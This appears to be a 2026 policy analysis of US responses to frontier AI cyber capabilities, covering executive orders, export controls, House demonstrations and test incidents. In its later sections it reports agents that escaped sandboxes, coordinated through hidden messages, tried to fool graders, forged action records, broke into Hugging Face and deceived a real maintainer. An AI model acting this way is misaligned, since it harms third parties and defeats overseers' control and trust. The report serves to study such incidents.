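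In early May CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. An executive order was ready for signature on 21 May, and technology executives were due to attend the signing. Under its voluntary terms, developers would let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release.

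Trump called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta since the previous evening. One person familiar with the discussions dismissed the order as "something doomers wanted". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported from its own sources that the signing was postponed because several of the executives could not come.

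Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) invites developers to submit models with advanced cyber capabilities, which it calls "covered frontier models". The government can then examine a submitted model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. The head of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order also tells agencies to strengthen their computer systems and creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury where government and industry can coordinate finding and fixing flaws. A separate clause states that the section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing.

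Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reported that Sacks had won the shorter window and pushed for the clause against licensing, and it described the earlier version as stricter. However, the lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable changes, the cut from 90 days to 30 and a formal role for the Secretary of Commerce. The firm's managing director, a former counsel to the vice president, thought Sacks had prevailed on timing but lost the larger dispute.

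The order selects models for review only by their cyber capabilities, which are what Mythos Preview had demonstrated. A model that could help make a biological weapon, or that resisted its operators' control, would fall outside the review unless it was also good at hacking.

### The restriction on foreign users

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took much more forceful action. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. Fable 5 was the version on general sale. The ban applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody.

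A demonstration seems to have prompted the letter. According to press reports summarised in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had reviewed the technique and seen it turn up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

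Anthropic was now making the argument that AISLE had made against it in April. It had a commercial reason to downplay this demonstration, and it had earlier had a reason to promote its own. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

Mayer Brown notes that before this rule, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and that it had said in three published opinions that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A customer with staff in Canada sued. On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose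 names it had shared with the government. This suggests that the voluntary system already put some pressure on developers.

### Fewer results in public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May, the Miami Herald reported, though it had not published all of them. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing evaluation reports while agencies put the executive order into effect. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication continue. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and noted that CAISI's reports had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

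The rest of the new system is also secret. The tests that define a covered model are classified, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the government would show the completed voluntary framework only to participating companies.

Keeping some of this private makes sense, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help someone do it. But secrecy makes the marketing objection harder to answer. In April the best reply to Marcus and LeCun was a published test by a public body that did not sell AI. If American testers publish nothing, outsiders will have to rely on foreign institutes such as AISI, or on the companies. Secrecy had similarly prolonged doubts about the Aurora test.

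### Did Mythos change policy?

Axios saw May's new testing agreements as a sharp change from an approach that had put innovation first "without guardrails". CSIS concluded from the June order that worry about Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. It noted that most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the order largely extended an existing practice to more agencies. The order still opens by crediting America's lead in AI to a refusal to regulate.

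The strongest evidence against the CSIS analysis is the letter of 12 June, which came after the analysis was published. A government that had promised not to interfere with the industry took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in one evening. No administration had done that before, and it is hard to imagine this one doing it in early 2025. But the letter doesn't fit the other reading well either. It applied to one company, set no safety standard that a model could meet, and rested on legal grounds concerning foreign military intelligence. Like the earlier ban on selling advanced chips to China, it was an attempt to keep a powerful technology from foreign adversaries.

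Officials who believed in the danger mostly wanted the model. The NSA used it, other agencies asked for it, and the White House tried to limit how many companies had access to it. The June order tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models. It does not limit how capable the next model may be. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had reacted the same way to the MAUD report in 1941.

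It made sense to want access to Mythos Preview, because it was very good at finding flaws, and the people who must repair a flaw have to find it before an attacker does. By October Anthropic was offering qualified security professionals three tiers of access to its most capable models, including a later version of Mythos. Access to a model that is dangerous because it won't accept correction would have no such benefit, so the response to Mythos is a poor guide to how the same officials would treat one.

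## Two demonstrations to one House committee

The Homeland Security Committee of the US House of Representatives hosted two demonstrations of dangerous AI in 2026. On 22 April, researchers brought in chatbots that anyone can download. On 13 May, Anthropic brought in Mythos, which only selected organisations could use at the time. Nobody planned the sessions as an experiment, but they allow a rough comparison of how similar audiences reacted to weak systems and a strong one.

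### Chatbots that never refuse

The April presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security. They brought several American and foreign models and concealed the models' names, according to a Politico article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026). The models had been altered so that they no longer refused harmful requests, which NCITE calls being "abliterated". The press called them "jailbroken", but that word often means tricking a chatbot with clever wording, which was unnecessary with these models.

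These models are easy to find. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, listed more than 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. People can run them on their own computers, so the companies that made the original models can't see what anyone asks.

NCITE (2026) reported that members of Congress and its own students asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence, and that the models gave detailed answers. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado mentioned a question about making a nuclear bomb and said the models "gave answers to all of those things". The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino of New York, asked about kidnapping a congressman. He told reporters that the model replied in less than three seconds and suggested where to look for the victim.

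Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access". He also said "Congress is light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. August Pfluger of Texas called what he saw "very scary" and wanted the government to work with the industry on guardrails, particularly to protect children.

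The session showed that such models exist and will answer harmful requests, which some of the audience hadn't known. It could not show whether the answers would work, and NCITE reported no test of them. Garbarino could probably judge a plan to kidnap a congressman, but few people in the room could have told a correct answer about explosives from a confidently worded wrong one. A nuclear bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply.

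The session also didn't show that the models added anything to a web search. NCITE had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on the celebration of America's 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. That comparison shows the effect of refusals, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody tried the same task with only a search engine. Members of Congress publish their office addresses and many of their appearances, so a search might have turned up much of what alarmed Garbarino.

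Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told NPR that an AI model is just an information system like a search engine. Nothing the members saw in April could have refuted him. Sam Hunter, one of the two NCITE researchers who led the session, gave NPR a better reply. He worries less about the information than about the encouragement. Unlike a list of search results, some altered models cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, and he fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to.

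Congressional staff saw an example when NCITE returned in September. One of them got a plan for a terrorist attack from a model and then typed "Should I do this?" The model replied, "Yes, you should," according to NCITE (2026). This is weak evidence about the disposition of AI systems in general, because somebody had deliberately removed this model's refusals, but it does show what a user of this model might read. Finding out whether such replies have ever led anyone to commit violence would require studying real cases.

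The April session added little danger of its own, since the models were already public and the meeting took place behind closed doors.

### Mythos and the bank

Anthropic's session in May was also closed. *New era of cyber threats* (Nickel and Miller, 2026), a Politico report, quoted members as they left. Lou Correa of California said the company had used Mythos to show "how to break into my bank account". Garbarino gave a fuller account in a June interview, which appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). He said Anthropic's staff asked the model to look for a weakness in a bank's systems and "empty accounts", and that the model did so. He said the model also found and repaired the flaw.

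The bank was almost certainly simulated, though neither congressman said so and Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment. Emptying real customers' accounts in front of a congressional committee would have been extraordinary, even with the bank's permission. Anthropic had also used a replica before, in July 2025, when it showed House members a simulated attack on a copy of the network of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers had broken into in 2017. The source is Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), a machine-written summary of the meeting, so it is only modest support.

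The accounts also differ on how far the attack went. Correa, speaking on the day, said the model analysed weaknesses in the code and that by using those weaknesses "they would be able to break in and steal". A committee aide quoted in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* said members saw how AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities", and did not mention a theft. Only Garbarino, six weeks later, described a completed theft. He may have remembered it correctly, or his account may have become somewhat exaggerated with time.

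The session's place on the ladder of realism depends on these details. If Mythos attacked genuine banking software on an isolated machine, the session was on the third rung. If Anthropic wrote both the banking software and its flaw for the demonstration, it was on the second, and a sceptic could say that the company had hidden something for its own model to find. Members had no obvious way to tell which was true. A frontier model can do much more than a downloaded chatbot, but a short demonstration of one can still be staged.

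In the April session, members chose and typed their own questions, so nobody could suspect the presenters of preparing the answers. In the May session, according to published accounts, Anthropic's staff gave the instructions. However, the claims about Mythos had better outside support, because the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model and published its results. NCITE's members-only chat used anonymous models and had no comparable outside support.

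### How alarmed the members were

Judging by what members told reporters, the weak models frightened them at least as much as the strong one. Pfluger's "very scary" and Ogles's "rather frightening" were reactions to the weak models in April. After the Mythos session, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said that it "made clear that we have entered a new era of cyber threats", which sounds grave but less frightened.

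Both presentations made the threat personal. Garbarino read a plan for kidnapping someone who held his job, and Correa talked about his own bank account. The April session came close to the "sufficiently scary" demonstration that people on AI-safety forums had proposed. It got leaders' attention, but they did not conclude that anyone should stop building stronger systems.

Both presenters also got further audiences. Anthropic was due back in Congress the same week to brief more members, and Garbarino said, "The more members that see it, the better." The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee and two senators told Politico they also wanted to see the model's hacking abilities. NCITE reports that its April audience was so shocked and impressed that the centre was invited back to present to the whole of Congress. On 1 September it set up seven laptops in the committee's hearing room.

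Don Bacon, the congressman for Omaha, visited all seven and had not known that such models existed. Hunter said the usual reaction was surprise that they exist and are so easy to get. Watching a model answer is close to proof that such models exist, but it is much weaker evidence that they make an attack more likely to succeed, because a model that writes useless plans also answers within seconds. Learning that the models exist may have alarmed members, and some of that alarm may have carried over to their judgment of how much the models help an attacker.

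Pedro Allende, the under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, attended in September. His explanation for the effect was that "seeing is believing", and he called typing in a planned attack and watching the reply "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department funds NCITE's work, so he had a reason to praise it, but his remark fits what members said. It also fits Palisade's experience with the cipher that its guests try to solve before the AI does. Taking part seems to persuade people even when the system is unremarkable.

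### The lessons they drew

The April session led members to talk about guardrails, and Axios reported that it gave them new urgency about regulating AI. But somebody had already removed the guardrails from the models they questioned. Stricter rules for ChatGPT or Claude would not affect a model already on someone's laptop. Regulation could reach such models in other ways, and NPR mentioned two: developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and websites can limit access to models altered for harmful purposes. Both have drawbacks, because the same knowledge and altered models also have legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations.

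Ogles, at least, seems to have left with a mistaken idea of the problem. In a video the committee's Republicans released, he described the software as available on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that the sites hosting these models are not black markets. The mistake matters because the police can try to close a black market, but a law against altered models would have to deal with large public websites and many harmless users.

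The conclusion in May was that the government should get the model. Garbarino wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, to run Mythos on its systems. Walkinshaw wanted state and local governments and the owners of critical infrastructure to have such tools. The committee aide told GovExec that the session had "reinforced the urgency" of access for federal agencies. Members also discussed safeguards for advanced models and how to keep advanced chips from China.

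Garbarino explained his position at greater length in June. He said Congress is slow and usually reacts after the event, but that anyone who watched these demonstrations would understand "that we need to act soon". By this he mostly meant giving defenders access to frontier models, since people can't work fast enough to fend off attacks at computer speed. He said, "I don't think we should slow down," but he wanted guardrails and government involvement in testing, and he welcomed the president's executive order of that month.

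This position is coherent, because if attackers will soon have similar tools, a delay at home might leave hospitals and water companies with unpatched software while someone abroad catches up. On the day of the Mythos session, Garbarino guessed that China could be only six to twelve months behind. His reasoning, like that of the other officials who wanted Mythos, would not apply to a system whose own behaviour was the danger.

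Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the committee, drew the competitive lesson more strongly. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) describes a closed war game he led in July, in which China had AI as capable as Mythos. An AI agent simulated cyberattacks on American ports, railways and utilities during a crisis over Taiwan, and members played the officials who had to respond. McCaul referred to the committee's briefings on Mythos and the destruction it could cause in the wrong hands, and concluded that this was the time to "gain a decisive American lead in the AI race".

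The difference between April and May probably comes partly from what each presenter offered. NCITE showed a threat with no ready solution, so members used the familiar word "guardrails". Anthropic showed the same model breaking in and repairing the damage, so the audience hardly needed to be told what to ask for. That lesson suited Anthropic, which sells access to its models, although this doesn't make it wrong.

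### What Congress did next

Neither demonstration has led to a law, and the committee's agenda that summer suggests that neither came close. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists 19 bills for debate on 24 June, and none mentions AI in its title. The list includes Garbarino's bill on airport screening, Evans's and Pfluger's bills on the department's intelligence office, and Walkinshaw's bill on fentanyl. That same week, Garbarino told interviewers that Congress needed to act soon. The House passed his screening bill and Evans's intelligence bill on 13 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Garbarino, Evans applaud House passage of their homeland security bills* (2026).

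A bill can contain more than its title indicates, and six or nine weeks is a short time to write one. General rules for AI companies would also go mainly through other committees.

The committee did act in smaller ways. A week after the April session, Garbarino and the chairman of the House committee on China opened an investigation into the spread of Chinese AI models, including ones that anyone can download. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) gave the reason as concern that Chinese companies were illicitly extracting capabilities from American models, rather than the foreign models NCITE had just shown members. In June, Ogles's subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity, where witnesses called for secure American AI and better basic precautions by state and local governments (House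 Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Mythos was getting so much attention that members might well have held that hearing without seeing it.

### A kidnapping plan changes hands

By late June, at least one news outlet had treated the two sessions as one. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) described Mythos emptying bank accounts, then reported that Anthropic had "also demonstrated far more nefarious uses". Its example was a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker. Garbarino had described such an answer in April, three weeks before Anthropic's session, and it came from one of NCITE's anonymous models.

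The mistake seems to be Raw Story's. Its article quoted a report by Punchbowl News, which attributed the plan only to "one unspecified model". (Punchbowl gave the time as 30 seconds, but in April Garbarino had said under three.) The committee's own summary of its work, published two days later, described the sessions separately. Garbarino also understood the difference, explaining in the June interview that with the new models a person can go beyond learning how to do something and "tell it to do it for you".

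One muddled article can't show how audiences in general remember demonstrations, but it does show how easily a weak demonstration can gain the reputation of a strong one. A reader of that article would think that the kidnapping plan came from a model under Anthropic's control and that keeping Mythos restricted would stop such plans from circulating, when in fact anyone could download a model that would write one.

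### How far to trust the comparison

The order of the sessions is one problem with comparing them. Members who attended in May may already have been alarmed by the April session. Anthropic had also announced Mythos Preview two weeks before NCITE's April session, and in the same week as that session, Anthropic and OpenAI gave committee staff separate classified briefings on their newest cyber models. Some of the urgency that members expressed after questioning the weak models may have come from what they had heard about the strong ones.

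The audiences overlapped, but nobody has published enough to tell by how much. Politico reported that the April briefing was for all House members, while NCITE later described its audience as the 33-member committee. The presenters were also different, since one was a university centre with government funding and the other was a company with a product. The harms differed too, and a terrorist attack may frighten people more than a bank robbery whatever software is involved, which could explain why the weaker system seemed so effective.

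Nobody measured what members believed before or after the demonstrations. The evidence is remarks by politicians who chose to speak to reporters, some of them in press releases from their own committee, and a politician can call something scary without committing to anything. Garbarino, the most quoted witness to both sessions, had apparently wanted to make AI-driven hacking "a bigger issue so Congress understands" before he saw either of them, in remarks that Matishak reported for The Record, so he was not a sceptic whom the demonstrations won over. By June he still thought that 95% of his colleagues "don't understand what the hell's going on".

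The organisers could have made a better comparison with little extra effort. They could have shown half the members Mythos first and the other half the downloaded models first, and asked everyone, before and after each session, how likely they thought a serious AI-assisted attack was and which measures they would vote for. The answers about votes would have been more useful, because both audiences already seemed willing to be alarmed.

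## Tests in which AI agents attacked real systems

The bank that Mythos emptied for the House committee was almost certainly simulated. Two months later, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into a real company while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in their own tests had also attacked outsiders. All three organisations were trying to measure a hazard, and their tests caused harm.

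### How the test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent has to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI disabled the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because a refusal could be mistaken for a lack of skill. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, which had no internet access, but they could all reach one shared service, a store of software packages.

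The problems began in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in the package store, and that some then used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI acknowledged in a longer technical report that staff decided the run did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July, the company rebuilt it, closed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

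The next day, an agent stuck on an exercise it had concluded was impossible worked out how to leave messages in folder names in the rebuilt store. Other agents found the messages and replied. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this message board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of these investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI-safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

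Within hours the agents knew how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this grader, and some turned to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, hoping to learn how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

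On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next day agents discovered previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's data processing and used them to run commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Many stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the attack ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents in the same tests then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

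When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or whose it was. It had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, because commercial models had refused to help. Their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. OpenAI's security monitoring detected something odd only on 19 July. OpenAI connected this to the attack the next day and announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

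In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers and wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the grader seemed to be the more common motive. They used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly wanting information about the grader and about 30 as mainly wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely, but under either explanation the agents were trying to cheat.

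### What it proved about capability

OpenAI designed the test to use real software in isolation, the third rung of the ladder of realism. The agents got out of the isolated environment, so the test ended on the fourth rung, in the real world.

The usual objections to laboratory results don't apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because the company's servers were in daily use and had a security team. When the UK institute tested Mythos Preview in April, nobody was defending the network and the testers had given the model access at the start. In a policy memo, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the break-in the first publicly verified case in which AI models broke into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves from beginning to end. People had directed the work in a 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude.

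A single copy of either model might not have been able to do this. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, many ran for days, and OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its customers can buy. The exposed credentials also helped. The defenders did win, although it took them several days.

The suspicion of a publicity motive is less persuasive here than it was with Mythos. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, noted that admitting a model hacked a company on its own is also a way of boasting about the model. But Hugging Face reported the attack five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was behind it, and a company seeking publicity could hardly have arranged that. The security researcher Jake Williams told Kahn and Forlini that he suspected an ordinary failure of control in OpenAI's lab, and asked why any business would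 trust the company with sensitive data again.

Williams was largely right about the failure of control. OpenAI had to switch off the models' refusals to measure their full ability, but it could still have monitored the agents. It already had software that reads a model's reasoning and flags misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company could therefore have made the same measurement without much of the harm.

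Most of the damage came from a model in internal use, as Barnett and Thiergart had warned it might. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale on 9 July.

### What the agents wrote about the rules

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The instructions for each exercise said to use only the intended flaw, and that any other approach would fail. The incident is therefore evidence about what the agents are inclined to do, as well as what they can do. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the industry wanted to know, among other things, how the model had rationalised its behaviour.

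Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and found none that concluded it was permitted. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in. A few refused. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did so.

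These transcripts are harder to explain away than the staged tests. A model that blackmails a fictional executive may be continuing the story as a thriller, and Gemini resisted shutdown mostly because its instructions conflicted. Nothing in the July agents' instructions directed them towards Hugging Face, and they described it in their reasoning as a real third party. The nearest thing to an order came from other agents. One agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on.

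OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is close to the instrumental convergence that some researchers fear. But the agents placed little value on their own survival. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs so that others could learn about the grader. One agent recruiting volunteers asked another to accept "permadeath", and the volunteer went ahead. This should surprise anyone who expected AI to fight for its own survival, but it is not especially comforting, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it may be harder to stop.

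Agents also developed ways to forge the record of their actions, so that it showed one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such forgeries. All those the investigators found were small tests. The agents aimed to fool the automatic grader, and signs that they wanted to deceive people were rare and weak. The investigators can't rule out a subtler forgery, which would have been harder to find.

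### Whether July was an outlier

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour "in an outlier scenario" that needed several unusual conditions at once: impossible exercises, models that keep trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The figures give this some support. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to take part. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its exercise, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

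OpenAI's own findings also weaken the outlier explanation. The company reviewed the research model's training and found that probing forbidden parts of the computer system became more common as training went on, as did the more serious kinds of secret communication. Training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original used a flaw in the test to access the original, copied it, and received a high reward. Training had therefore strengthened the habit before the agents reached ExploitGym, and the impossible exercises there at most triggered it. Impossible tasks aren't rare in ordinary use either, because people often ask for things that can't be done with the tools they have provided.

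The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring at this scale. If it had applied evenly to the attack, which is only a rough guess, there would still have been seven attackers instead of 700, and it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the credentials.

How bad the disposition looks depends on which agents one counts. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, which would mean that about 7% of them attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues write of tens of thousands, which would make the share lower. But nearly all the agents that found the board during the attack joined in. The share of all agents is the better guide to how often such a model will misbehave on an ordinary day, while the share among agents that found the board is more useful for predicting what happens once misbehaviour has started and other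 agents can see it.

The 700 attackers are not independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all ran on the same model and they read one another's messages. An observer should treat the incident as one very detailed observation of how this model behaves in a large group, and perhaps a second, weaker one about GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues did not examine some of the most important questions, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it arose in training. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and they could not question the research model. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of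 the agent it was reading about, and they warn that this may have made their account too charitable to the agents.

### Anthropic's agents and the British test

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its agents had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Reuters reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). Anthropic found two recurring faults: "biased reasoning", in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company was most concerned about a case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Anthropic arranged for METR to review the incidents.

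The first fault, mistaking the internet for part of the exercise, is a more innocent explanation than any in the Hugging Face transcripts. Correcting an agent that has made this mistake should stop it, but a reckless agent might carry on anyway.

The institute had its own incident that month. It had run a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. On 28 July it discovered that agents in 10 of those runs had acted against real people or organisations without permission, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. These actions occurred in about 8% of runs, but the rate for Mythos 5 alone was probably higher because that figure covers several models.

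In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute said it had never before seen an agent deceive a real person this severely without being prompted. It found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the institute searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour and is building live monitoring into future ones. Like OpenAI, the institute had been running dangerous tests without watching them closely enough to step in.

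Unlike the executive in the blackmail experiment, the maintainer was a real person, and nobody had written that part of the story.

### What the companies changed

In its August statement, OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In response, it shut down the research model, locked its files away, and paused parts of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, they would probably have stopped the run that they allowed to continue on 27 June.

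Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger predicted in 2022 that a warning shot would mainly influence AI companies and the researchers inside them. The July 2026 incident is the best evidence so far that they were right, although the pause lasted only two weeks. OpenAI also cited the abilities of its next model as a reason for its new safeguards, so the incident may not fully explain them.

### What Washington did

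Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the House and cited the attack as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, however, the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside had heard of the attack. Developers would have to report only a short list of serious incidents, and only those that happen outside "structured testing". The agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the bill would probably not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

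Existing law has the same gap. Covino and colleagues judge that the incident falls below the thresholds in the AI laws of California, Illinois and New York, and no federal rule requires companies to report on models they use only internally. The June executive order's voluntary reviews cover models that developers plan to release. The public's information about the July events comes from companies and a British institute that chose to publish it.

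Rozen reported that House Democrats sent two letters on 10 August. Twenty-nine members asked OpenAI how it monitors agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its controls. Twenty-two asked Anthropic what safety measures it had adopted since its agents broke into the three companies. Both groups called for hearings. The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause work on new models. The administration had said very little about the incidents, and three days earlier President Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

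*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a Senate subcommittee hearing held on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained that criminal law usually requires proof of a person's intent, which is difficult to establish when an AI agent chose the target. He suggested making companies liable without proof of fault when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face attack would probably not have met that test either.

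The senators disagreed about whether to slow down, but not along party lines. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also feared falling behind and said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China would press ahead, asking why a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. His question was a good one, but it concerns what China would tolerate at home, while Ernst and Peters were worried about who would have the stronger models.

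Hawley and Ohm discussed liability in general terms, but a court may soon have to decide the matter. The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law against unauthorised access to computers. The group is not seeking money, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious.

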